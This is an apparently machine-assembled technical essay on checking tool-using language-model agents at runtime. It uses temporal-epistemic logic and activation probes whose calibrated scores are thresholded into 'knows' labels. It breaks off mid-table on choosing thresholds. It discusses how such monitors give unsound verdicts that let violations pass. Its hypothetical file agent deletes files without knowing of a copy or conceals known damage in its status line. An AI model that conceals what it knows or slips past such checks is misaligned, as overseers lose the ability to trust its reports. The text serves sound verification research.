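# Thresholding Probe Scores into Knowledge Predicates for Verifying AI Agents

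## Requirements that depend on what an agent knows

Runtime verification checks a single run of a system, finished or still under way, against a formal requirement. Model checking, a related technique, covers every run the system could produce, but needs a model of the whole system. Researchers now apply runtime verification to AI agents, which here means language models that act by calling tools such as a file system or a mail server. They check the agent's trace, which is the recorded sequence of its steps, including its messages, tool calls and tool results.

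Most requirements in this field concern an agent's actions, such as authenticating before it reads customer data, but some concern its knowledge. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete a file only if it knows that a second copy exists. Checking this rule requires establishing what the agent knew when it deleted the file, which a log of the deletion doesn't show. One proposal is to infer this from the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the activations into a score, and a threshold turns the score into "knows" or "does not know". A temporal-logic checker then treats this label as if it were an observed fact.

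### One agent and two requirements

Consider an agent that tidies a shared folder. At every step it makes one tool call and fills in a status line for the file's owner. Two requirements apply to it:

- **R1:** G(delete → K copy). The agent deletes the file only if it knows that a second copy exists.
- **R2:** G(K corrupt → report). If the agent knows that the copy is corrupt, it reports this at that step.

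G means "at every step", and the arrow means that whenever the left side holds, the right side must hold too. The atom *delete* is true at a step where the agent deletes the file, and *report* is true at a step where the status line flags the copy as corrupt. The knowledge atoms K copy and K corrupt describe what the agent knows when it chooses its action, with the results of earlier steps in its context but not the result of the current step. This timing matters for R1 because a deletion command may return a message that mentions the surviving copy, and an agent that learns of the copy from that message has already deleted the file.

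Here is a short trace, with the truth about the agent's knowledge simply stipulated.

| Step | Tool call | Latest result in the context | K copy | K corrupt | delete | report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list /work | none | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | list /archive | /work holds report.pdf | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | test the archived file | /archive holds report.pdf too | yes | no | no | no |
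| 4 | read the backup log | the archived file is damaged | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | delete /work/report.pdf | the log lists no third copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The trace satisfies both requirements, but a careful owner would still be unhappy because the agent has deleted the good file and kept the damaged one. R1 concerns only whether a copy exists, and R2 concerns only the flag.

### Temporal operators on a finite trace

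Four operators are enough for requirements of this kind. The definitions below are for a trace that ends.

| Operator | Holds at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at i and at every later step | G(delete → K copy) |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at i or at some later step | F report |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step j, at or after i, and φ holds at every step from i up to j − 1 | ¬delete U K copy |
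| O φ (once) | φ holds at i or at some earlier step | O report |

Small changes of operator change what the agent has to do. R2 requires the agent to keep the flag up for as long as it knows of the damage. With G(K corrupt → O report), one report would satisfy the requirement permanently, and with G(K corrupt → F report), the agent could delay reporting until the last step. The formula ¬delete U K copy looks like R1, but it stops restricting deletion at the first step where the agent knows of the copy. It therefore permits a much later deletion, when the agent may have lost track of the copy. Unlike R1, it also fails on a trace where the agent never learns of a copy and never deletes anything.

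A checker can use a technique called progression to process the trace in one pass, keeping only what remains to be satisfied. It splits G φ into "φ now, and G φ from the next step on", F φ into "φ now, or F φ from the next step on", and φ U ψ into "ψ now, or else φ now and φ U ψ from the next step on". At each step the checker fills in the truth values of the atoms, simplifies the formula, and carries the remainder to the next step. For O φ it keeps one bit of memory. When the trace ends, an outstanding G counts as satisfied and an outstanding F or U as failed. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use progression in TRAC, a compliance monitor that updates the formula after a labeler translates the agent's inputs and outputs into propositions.

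On the table's trace, the checker has nothing to test for R1 until step 5, where *delete* is true and it looks up K copy. R2 becomes active at step 4. If the agent had deleted at step 2, the checker could have declared R1 violated immediately, because no later step can make a violated G requirement true. An F requirement can't fail before the trace ends. For this reason, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) blocks tool calls only on constraints that a partial trace can already refute, and checks the others on the finished trace.

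### The standard meaning of K

None of this says what makes K copy true. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, has a standard answer in terms of possible worlds, which Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, set out. A structure M consists of a set of worlds, a record of which basic propositions hold in each, and for every agent a relation ~ that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. Then

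(M, s) ⊨ K p  if and only if  (M, t) ⊨ p for every world t with s ~ t.

The agent knows p in world s when p holds in every world that could be the actual one as far as the agent can tell. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with three cards, A, B and C. Two players get one card each, and the third card stays face down. A player who holds A cannot distinguish the deal where the other player has B from the deal where the other player has C, so she knows that the other player holds B or C, but not which.

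The file agent at step 2 is in the same position. Some of the worlds that fit its information contain a second copy of report.pdf and some do not, so K copy and K ¬copy are both false. Listing /archive rules out the worlds without a copy, so K copy is true from step 3 on.

For computer systems, Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, give the relation a concrete form. Every agent has a local state, and a global state is the combination of all the local states with the state of the environment. Two global states are indistinguishable for an agent exactly when its local state is the same in both. The definition brings several laws with it:

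- K p → p: what the agent knows is true.
- K(p → q) → (K p → K q): the agent knows the consequences of what it knows.
- K p → K K p, and ¬K p → K ¬K p: the agent knows what it knows and what it does not know.

Given such a model, a program can verify formulas that combine time and knowledge. One example in Lomuscio and Penczek is a protocol by which diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who it was. Each diner's local state records whether the two coins he sees match, whether he paid, and whether the number of announced differences was odd. Model checkers can handle eight or more diners, with state spaces of about 10<sup>36</sup> states.

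### Why the definition fits a language model badly

Nobody has a list of global states for a language model agent. A modeller could hope to use part of one, but would then have to choose which worlds to include, a choice the diners' protocol did not require. For example, a directory listing can be out of date. If the modeller includes worlds where the file server returns stale listings, no listing ever gives the agent K copy, and if the modeller excludes them, every listing does. Fagin and colleagues make the same kind of choice in a textbook example, where a person walking through San Francisco knows that the sun is shining, on the assumption that he does not consider it possible that he is hallucinating.

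The deeper problem is with the local state. For a language model, the natural candidate is its context, all the text it has to go on at that step. Suppose the listing of /archive ran to four thousand lines and report.pdf was on line 3,112. Every admitted world that produces this text contains a copy, so K copy is true by definition, regardless of how the model processed line 3,112. K copy remains true even if the model then tells the owner that no backup exists. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge this idealisation, describing the properties of this notion of knowledge as those a perfect reasoner with perfect introspection might have.

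Taking the activations as the local state does not help much. Two different contexts almost always produce at least slightly different activations, and under the definition any difference is enough to tell two situations apart. The agent would again know nearly everything that its context determines. The definition does not depend on whether a piece of information affects what the model does next.

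Whether this distinction matters to a verifier depends on the requirement. Under R1, if the agent overlooks the line in the four-thousand-line listing and deletes anyway, a copy still exists and the owner loses nothing. If the agent deletes after a listing with no copy in it, K copy is false and the check catches it. The context reading of K is therefore defensible for R1. It is harder to defend for R2, because it puts an agent in breach for failing to report damage that it had evidence of but did not take in. Some owners will want the agent to have a duty to notice. Others mean by R2 that the agent must not conceal what it has noticed, but under the context reading an inattentive agent is in breach as well as a deceptive one. The case for looking inside the model rests mostly on requirements against concealment.

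### What existing trace checkers read

The published checkers for agent traces use only what can be observed from outside the model. Elkoussy and Perez's framework, AgentLTL, records each step as a tool name, its arguments, the result and the position in the trace. Its atoms are facts about these records: whether a call occurred, the order of calls, their arguments and results, and the number of calls. A typical rule, G(search → F cite), requires the agent to eventually follow every search with a citation.

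TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, checks conversations the way AgentLTL checks tool calls. According to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), it treats the conversation as the trace, grounds messages into atoms and checks them against formulas of past-time temporal logic, which includes O.

Other systems use different atoms but don't read them from inside the network. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents AGENT-C, which enforces temporal constraints on tool calls while the model is generating them. It reports 100% conformance on its benchmarks, a figure that covers calls and their order. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, with atoms for the tools it will call and for whether each argument comes from a trusted source. It uses a branching-time logic because a plan has many possible futures,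 whereas a recorded trace has one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property as a temporal formula over propositions that come from the sequence of actions and states, which leaves no obvious place for K.

In such a system the nearest thing to R1 is a rule about evidence:

G(delete → O listed),

where *listed* is true at a step whose tool result shows a second copy. This is cheap to check and does much of the work. It parts from R1 in several places, though. It faults an agent that learned of the copy from the owner's message and never listed the archive. It passes an agent that listed the archive an hour ago when somebody has removed the copy since, although knowledge in the standard sense would have lapsed with the copy. And it passes the agent that overlooked line 3,112.

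AgentLTL's own rule against hallucination shows the opposite case, where an agent may know something that the trace contains no evidence for. The rule requires every identifier in the agent's final answer to have appeared in some tool output. Elkoussy and Perez tested it on questions about where functions and classes are located in 16 Python code repositories. It flags an agent that names the right file from memory without opening anything, which is sensible when the agent's memory can differ from the repository.

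Two other papers come closer to checking knowledge, though their methods still use only messages. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) covers workflows with several agents, where an event can appear earlier in the common log and still be unknown to the agent that must now choose, because no message has carried it there. Its past-time operators therefore range only over the events visible to that agent. This captures what information could have reached the agent, much as the possible-worlds definition does, but not what the agent did with it. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) states that a runtime check "must inspect either the generating network or the continuation's support", and its verifier checks for that support in the conversation.

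Knowledge atoms would also make R1 easier to enforce. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the common per-call guardrails because they check each pending tool call without considering the history of the trace. With a trustworthy label for K copy, such a guardrail could still enforce R1, because the truth value of K copy at the present step already reflects everything relevant in that history, including the listings and the owner's messages.

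### From activations to a verdict

A probe is meant to supply that label. It is a small classifier, often a single linear function, trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as "the model represents this statement as true". *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), an early example, gave a model a short narrative and a statement of belief. It trained a separate linear probe on every attention head (one of the parallel units inside a layer) to predict whether the statement was true for an all-seeing oracle and whether it was true for the story's protagonist. Probes on some heads could recover only the oracle's belief, while probes on others could recover both, so what a probe can recover depends on where in the network it is applied. Short stories are also very different from an agent's trace, which contains listings and error messages.

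Applied to R1 and R2, the whole chain looks like this:

```
activations → probe score → calibrated probability → knowledge label → verdict
|------------ at every step, for every knowledge atom -------------|  |whole trace|
```

Suppose that at step 5 the probe for "a second copy of report.pdf exists" takes the activations from just before the deletion command and returns a score of 0.83. Raw scores tend to be too high or too low, so a correction fitted on labelled examples changes 0.83 to, say, 0.71. If the correction is good, the score is calibrated, meaning that the property holds in 71% of cases with a corrected score of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.7, the label is "knows", so the checker enters K copy = true at step 5 and finds R1 satisfied. A score of 0.99 would have led to the same entry, because thresholding discards how close the case was. Some of the alternatives keep this information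 by carrying the probabilities into the logic.

The knowledge atom in this scheme is a label assigned by a classifier, not the K of the possible-worlds definition. Lomuscio and Penczek restrict their survey to work that treats knowledge as a full modality, evaluated over sets of global states, and distinguish this work from approaches that use "a simple predicate". The label is such a predicate, and none of the laws listed above holds for it automatically, not even K p → p.

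As of October 2026, no published system appears to run the whole chain from a model's activations to a verdict on a formula that combines time and knowledge. The closest work is *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which trains linear probes on an agent's activations at each step of a task. It derives the training labels from estimated step-by-step rewards, using a method that bounds the probability of a labelling error. But the probes separate success from failure, not known statements from unknown ones. Connecting a probe's output to such a formula would not be hard, because AgentLTL accepts open predicates, which are Boolean functions that the user writes, and one of these could look up a stored knowledge label for the current step. The harness around the agent would have to log activations, which rules out models that a developer can access only through an outside company's API.

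### Unsound and incomplete verdicts

Progression, the temporal part of this chain, always returns the right verdict if the atoms have the right truth values. The tool log gives the truth value of *delete*, and also of *report* if the status line has a fixed format. Errors come from the knowledge labels, and they can make a verdict unsound or verification incomplete. A verdict is unsound if the verifier returns "satisfied" on a trace that violates the requirement. Verification is incomplete if the verifier fails to certify a trace that satisfies the requirement, for instance by raising a false alarm.

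Suppose the agent deletes the file at step 2, before it has looked in the archive. It does not know of any copy, so the deletion violates R1. If the probe still scores above the threshold, perhaps because the folder's name contains the word "backup", the checker passes the trace and the verdict is unsound. In the original trace, the agent does know of the copy at step 5. If the probe's label there is "does not know", the checker reports a violation that did not happen.

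The same mistakes have the opposite effects under R2. An agent that knows of the damage at step 4 and leaves the flag down has violated R2, but the checker detects this only if the label is "knows". A wrong "does not know" therefore leads to an unsound verdict. A wrong "knows" leads to a false alarm if the agent has noticed nothing and reports nothing at that step.

| | Label wrongly "knows" | Label wrongly "does not know" |
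|---|---|---|
| R1, at a step with a deletion | unsound: the violation passes | incomplete: false alarm |
| R2, at a step without a report | incomplete: false alarm | unsound: the violation passes |

At all other steps, such as when the agent is listing directories, a wrong label for K copy does not affect R1.

Designers of verification tools usually decide in advance which of the two failures to accept. Nikolaou and colleagues, for example, model a loop in an agent's plan as if it could stop after any number of rounds. This may block some safe plans, but it doesn't hide any violation across the loop's iterations. Avoiding both failures is rare even without probes. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and harmless to the agent's usefulness. A threshold on a probe score does not guarantee against either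 failure. Raising it makes wrong "knows" labels rarer and wrong "does not know" labels more common, which protects the owner under R1 but exposes the owner under R2. K copy and K corrupt will therefore generally need separate thresholds.

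## What a probe score measures, and how it is calibrated

At step 5 the file agent's probe returned 0.83, which a correction turned into 0.71. For 0.71 to be a probability, it has to be the probability of some event, and people use "the agent knows of the copy" loosely for at least four:

- p is true: a second copy exists.
- The model represents p as true: something in its activations stands for "a second copy exists", correctly or not.
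- The model will act on p: what it does next depends on there being a copy.
- The model knows p: K copy holds.

All four hold when the agent has read an accurate listing and deletes the file because of it. But some can hold without the others, even in ordinary cases.

| What happened before the deletion | p is true | represents p | acts on p | knows p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another process removed the copy after the listing | no | yes | yes | no |
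| The agent guessed from the folder name "backup" and was right | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The listing showed the copy, but the model overlooked that line and deleted anyway | yes | no | no | only on the context reading of K |
| The model took in the copy, but would have deleted the file without one | yes | yes | no | yes |

R1 is about the last column. A perfect detector of whether p is true would wrongly pass the lucky guess, and a perfect detector of what the model represents would wrongly pass the stale listing, where the owner loses the file.

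### Training labels decide which event

A probe learns to predict whatever label its developer attached to the training examples. Suppose a developer has recorded steps at which the agent was about to delete something. Labelling each step by checking whether the copy is on the disk produces a probe for "p is true". The developer could instead rerun each step with the copy edited out of the listing and record whether the agent's action changes, which produces a probe for "the model will act on p". To label for knowledge, the developer would have to check both that the copy exists and that the context contains good evidence of it. Logs don't show what the model represents, so any label for that is a proxy, such as the model's answer when asked about p.

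Researchers mostly label statements by what they themselves know about the world. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this practice, using the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can label this sentence false by checking a map, but that label does not show how the model classifies it. The paper also argues that a probe should allow for statements that are neither true nor false for the model.

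Labels based on facts about the world can still produce a probe for the model's representations if the labels and representations agree on most of the training examples. But many other properties also agree with those labels. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that training sets need settled, unambiguous claims, and that on such claims "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". It describes an earlier truth probe, trained without negated sentences, whose accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negations. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) acknowledges that its own probes cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds coherence and likelihood as possible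 confounds. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe may also recover truth from somebody else's perspective.

Testing a probe on cases where the model is wrong about the world can help show which of the two the probe tracks. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests models finetuned on false facts. When a system prompt told a model about this finetuning, the probe's reading dropped more for false claims that came from a prompt than for those implanted by finetuning. The world was the same in both conditions, so the reading depended on something about the model. An equivalent test set for the file agent would be full of stale listings, suggestive folder names and overlooked lines.

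### From activations to a score

A linear probe computes

s = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

Here x is the vector of activations at one layer and one position in the text, w holds one weight per dimension, and b is a constant. The sum z = w·x + b measures how far the activations lie along the direction w, and σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the training labels as likely as possible.

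The result looks like a probability, and it would be one if the log-odds of the label really were a linear function of x and the developer had enough examples to estimate that function. Developers rarely have enough examples. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect correct answers to medical questions, using 800 examples and activations with between 2,304 and 4,096 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear function can generally separate the training labels perfectly, and then multiplying all the weights by ten fits the labels even better. Only the penalty on large weights keeps training from increasing them indefinitely. The size of that penalty, which the developer chose for other reasons, therefore heavily affects how extreme the scores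 are.

For one question about p-values in this study, the probe gave a wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Calibration on further examples changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249. The wrong answer still scores higher, but the scores no longer indicate near-certainty.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers that return an unbounded number rather than a probability. His method carries over to probes:

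1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training the probe. The documentation of a standard software library, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, also asks for new data here, because a classifier separates its own training examples better than it will separate anything else.
2. Compute z for each of them.
3. Find the two numbers a and c for which q = σ(a·z + c) makes the labels most likely. This is a logistic regression with a single input. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, give a fitting algorithm that provably converges.
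4. From then on, report q in place of s.

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the file agent's raw score of 0.83 (z = 1.59) becomes σ(0.89) = 0.71, and a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.92. The slope a corrects scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5, and c corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling, a common simplification, fits only the slope.

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, which *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) confirmed for all 22 combinations of model and task that it tested. So Platt scaling cannot make a probe better at telling cases apart. A cutoff of 0.7 on q accepts the same steps as a cutoff of 0.82 on s, but the 0.7 can be read as an estimated probability.

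Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a sigmoid curve and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It sorts the held-out examples by score, starts with each label (1 or 0) as its own estimate, and merges neighbours wherever the estimates go down, replacing them with their average. Take eight examples:

| Raw score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
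|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The label 1 at score 0.25 is followed by a 0, so the two merge to 0.5. The next label is also 0, which is below 0.5, so all three merge to 0.33. Labels between 0.70 and 0.90 merge in the same way. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that the fitted probability within every merged segment equals the observed share of successes. On these eight examples, though, a single success at the top gives a fitted probability of 1.

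Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression by which distortions each method suits and how much data it needs. Isotonic regression can follow any increasing curve, but it overfits when examples are scarce, as labelled agent steps are. Mishra and colleagues had only about 100 calibration examples, and Platt scaling worked much better for them.

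### Measuring calibration

Two measures are in common use. For n cases with scores s<sub>i</sub> and labels y<sub>i</sub> (1 or 0), the Brier score is the mean squared error:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (s<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the observed share of positives, weighting each bin by its number of cases n<sub>b</sub>:

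ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n) · |mean score in b − observed share in b|

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled steps, and to keep the arithmetic short the probe returns only five different scores.

| Raw score | Steps | Steps where the agent knows | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 150 | 54 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
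| 0.70 | 150 | 96 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is (600 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.06) / 1,000 = 0.078. This probe is overconfident, and a tutorial by Flach describes the remedy as pushing the scores toward the centre. Replacing each score with the observed share brings the ECE to zero on these steps.

The Brier score falls only slightly, from 0.197 to 0.190. Most of the score comes from how poorly the probe separates knowing from not knowing, which recalibration cannot fix. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a probe is good. A constant score of 0.5 would also have an ECE of zero here, because the agent knows at exactly half of the steps, but its Brier score would be 0.25.

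ECE and the Brier score can also rank real probes differently. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network. After Platt scaling, the network had the lower ECE (0.039 against 0.072), but the linear probe had the lower Brier score (0.184 against 0.196). With little data, the simpler probe seems safer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 600 training examples per domain, logistic regression gave the best-calibrated correctness probes, and small neural networks substantially increased calibration error in every domain.

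Mishra and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.341 for raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression. Their benchmark for good calibration is 0.05, which only one of their 16 combinations of model and writing style reached. This is strict for their sample because, with ten bins and about 100 test items, even a perfectly calibrated score could show an ECE of nearly 0.1 by chance, but the raw mean is far too high for chance to explain.

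### What calibration guarantees at a threshold

Suppose the scores are calibrated and the verifier labels a step "knows" whenever the score is at least t. Among steps scored s, the label is right in a share s of cases. The expected share of right labels among all accepted steps is then the average of their scores, and since each of those scores is at least t, so is the average. Hence

P(agent does not know | score ≥ t) ≤ 1 − t.

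With t = 0.7, at most 30% of the "knows" labels are wrong in expectation, and usually fewer, because most accepted scores lie above the threshold. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, use the same reasoning for systems in which a small model passes the queries it is unsure of to a larger one. They predict how often such a system answers correctly by integrating the calibrated confidence over the accepted queries. They note that routing works without calibration, but predicting error rates accurately requires it. For example, in the table above, a raw threshold of 0.9 suggests at most 10% errors, but 60 of the 300 accepted labels (20%) are wrong.

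The bound does not directly limit the false-positive rate α, the share of cases where the agent does not know but the verifier labels it "knows". For example, an agent makes 1,000 deletions and knows of a copy at 900 of them. A calibrated probe scores 900 of the 1,000 steps at 0.95 and the other 100 at 0.45.

| Score | Steps | Agent knows | Agent does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
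| 0.45 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

At t = 0.9 the verifier accepts 900 steps, and 45 of these labels are wrong. That is 5%, comfortably within the bound of 10%. But there are only 100 steps at which the agent does not know, and the verifier accepts 45 of them, so α is 45%. Under R1 those are the violations, and nearly half of them pass. All that follows from calibration is

α ≤ (1 − t) · P(score ≥ t) / P(agent does not know),

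which here allows anything up to 90%. The better the agent usually behaves, the weaker this limit becomes. An owner who asks "how many of the approved deletions were bad?" gets an answer from calibration, but one who asks "how many of the bad deletions did the check catch?" needs error rates measured separately on knowing and not-knowing cases.

### Calibrated on average, wrong where it matters

Calibration is defined over a population of cases, but a requirement often uses the labels from only a small part of it. R1 uses K copy only at deletions. Suppose the probe returns 0.9 at 1,000 steps and the agent knows at 900 of them, so the probe is perfectly calibrated over those steps. Of these steps, 950 are listings and file reads, where the agent knows 880 times, and 50 are deletions, where it knows 20 times. At the deletions, 60% of the "knows" labels are wrong. A developer should calibrate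 the probe for K copy on deletions, and the one for K corrupt on steps without a report.

Writing style alone can produce such subgroups. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical questions as textbook prose, patients' questions, clinical notes and internet slang. A probe trained on the textbook version ranked answers nearly as well in the other styles, losing about 0.10 in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The scale of the scores changed much more. For one model, Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. Each of these is the best cutoff on 200 test items, so some of the variation is noise, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a range from 0.04 to 1.00. An agent's context mixes listings, error messages and chat, which probably differ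 in style at least as much as the four versions of the medical questions.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* has a similar finding for probes trained on plain text and applied to statements inside a chat template. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another, and only the offset of the scores changed. The study therefore reports differences between scores, but a verifier with a fixed threshold has to use absolute scores.

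The problem isn't limited to probes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put a threshold on the probability a model gives when asked whether its own answer is correct. Moon calibrated this method on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another. At a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse on the second set than a prompt that simply allowed the model to abstain.

### When the base rate changes

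The proportion of knowing cases may also differ between calibration and use. If the developer calibrated on steps where the agent knew of a copy half the time, and in the owner's folders it knows only 20% of the time, every score is too high. There is a simple correction, provided that knowing steps still produce the same distribution of scores as before, and so do not-knowing steps. With π for the old share of knowing cases and π′ for the new one,

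new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The calibrated 0.71 from step 5 corresponds to odds of 0.71/0.29 = 2.45. Multiplying by the correction factor, (0.2/0.8)/(0.5/0.5) = 0.25, gives new odds of 0.61, or a probability of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.7, the label changes from "knows" to "does not know", and R1 goes from satisfied to violated on the same trace. A step would need a score of about 0.90 before correction to pass after it.

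In Platt scaling, the correction adds a constant, here log 0.25 = −1.39, to c and does not change the slope. It also does not change the error rates α and β of any fixed cutoff on the raw score, because these depend only on the two distributions that the correction assumes are stable.

That assumption can fail. If the owner's archive has much longer listings than the calibration data, the agent may have guessed from a folder name in more of the not-knowing steps, and those steps may have higher scores than steps where it had no basis for a guess. In that case, no single factor can correct the scores. The developer also has to find out π′, which in practice means labelling some of the owner's traces.

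### A model that always answers YES

A model's own answers can also have a misplaced offset. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The test used 30 proof structures, each written out for 20 subject areas. Each of these 600 arguments appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. The model answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions generated by fixed rules.

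Villuri and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations and always tested them on a proof structure not seen in training. The probes separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, and a cutoff of 0.5 classified 89.8% of the items correctly. Some of that signal has little to do with logic, because a negated sentence can look implausible by itself. A control probe on activations from the conclusion alone, without any premises, reached an AUC of 0.817. But when the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the control fell to 0.592 while the full probe stayed at 0.915, so the model did compute something from the premises.

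The researchers looked for where this information gets lost. When the model has to choose between YES and NO, it answers YES if the margin (the raw output score for YES minus the one for NO) is above zero, and NO otherwise. Even without a probe, the margin ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even for the most clearly invalid conclusions. Moving the cutoff fixed most of this problem.

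| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers as given | 50.0% |
| One new cutoff on the margin, fitted on other proof structures | 81.0% |
| Cutoff at the median margin | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Probe with a cutoff of 0.5 | 89.8% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 90.2% |

The median cutoff uses only the fact that half of the conclusions are valid, and it did as well as the fitted cutoff. The worked examples had much the same effect as changing the cutoff. They moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and largely preserved the order of the items.

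Across 90 variations of prompt and model, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). A cutoff fitted for one phrasing worked only partly for another. In another 30 variations, the model had to answer with arbitrary letters. Some larger models then ranked the items almost perfectly backwards, which no new cutoff can fix.

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks as models get larger, from 0.076 in AUC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that, in their two larger models, asking the model whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes" worked about as well as the probe. A developer who can see output probabilities may therefore not need a probe for simple yes-or-no facts. It is less clear whether this extends to agents, since an agent choosing a tool call has many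 options and no single margin to read.

Villuri and colleagues also tested their method on a task about an ant walking through a grid, with paths too long for the model to follow, and the probe's AUC was only 0.581. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Their positive result is therefore limited to synthetic English puzzles and models of at most 8 billion parameters. They did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

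### Whether an unused signal is knowledge

Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear classifier can predict this from the model's activations. By that definition, the 0.6B model knows a great deal. Herrmann and Levinstein require more, counting a representation as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on suitable questions, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to work out what to say.

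A researcher can test whether a model uses what a probe reads by changing the activations along the probe's direction and observing the output. *The Geometry of Truth* did this with several kinds of probe. One used the direction from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones, and another used logistic regression. The two classified statements about equally well, but changing activations along the first direction affected the model's answers more in seven of eight conditions, often by a wide margin. A probe's accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe reads.

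By this standard, the YES-answering model is an intermediate case. The signal shifts the output margin in the right direction, and four examples are enough to make it determine the answer. Calling that knowledge seems reasonable. It would be much less reasonable if a probe could decode the signal at a middle layer but the signal had no effect on anything later.

For the file agent, the answer matters most under R2. Suppose the agent's status line always says "copy fine" because of the same kind of displaced cutoff, while a probe clearly detects the damage from the agent's activations. If the probe's result is labeled "knows", the checker reports a violation. The owner would want to know that the copy is corrupt, but the rule is meant to catch concealment, and the fault here is a status line that never changes, which calls for a new cutoff or a better prompt.

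Under R1, an unused signal has the opposite effect and lets the deletion pass. K copy is true if the model has registered the copy, even if it would have deleted the file anyway. Checking whether the deletion depends on what the agent knows would require rerunning the step without the copy in the listing to see whether the agent still deletes the file.

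## Choosing a threshold, and the error rates that result

In the running example, the verifier labels a step "knows" when the calibrated score is at least 0.7, but nothing so far justifies that number. Suppose the developer has 1,000 deletions by the file agent and has established for each one whether the agent knew of a second copy. It knew in 750 cases. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the calibrated probe returns only six different scores. The verifier can use any of these scores as the threshold, and each choice determines both error rates.

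| Score | Agent knows | Does not know | α with the cutoff here | β with the cutoff here | Correct "knows" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
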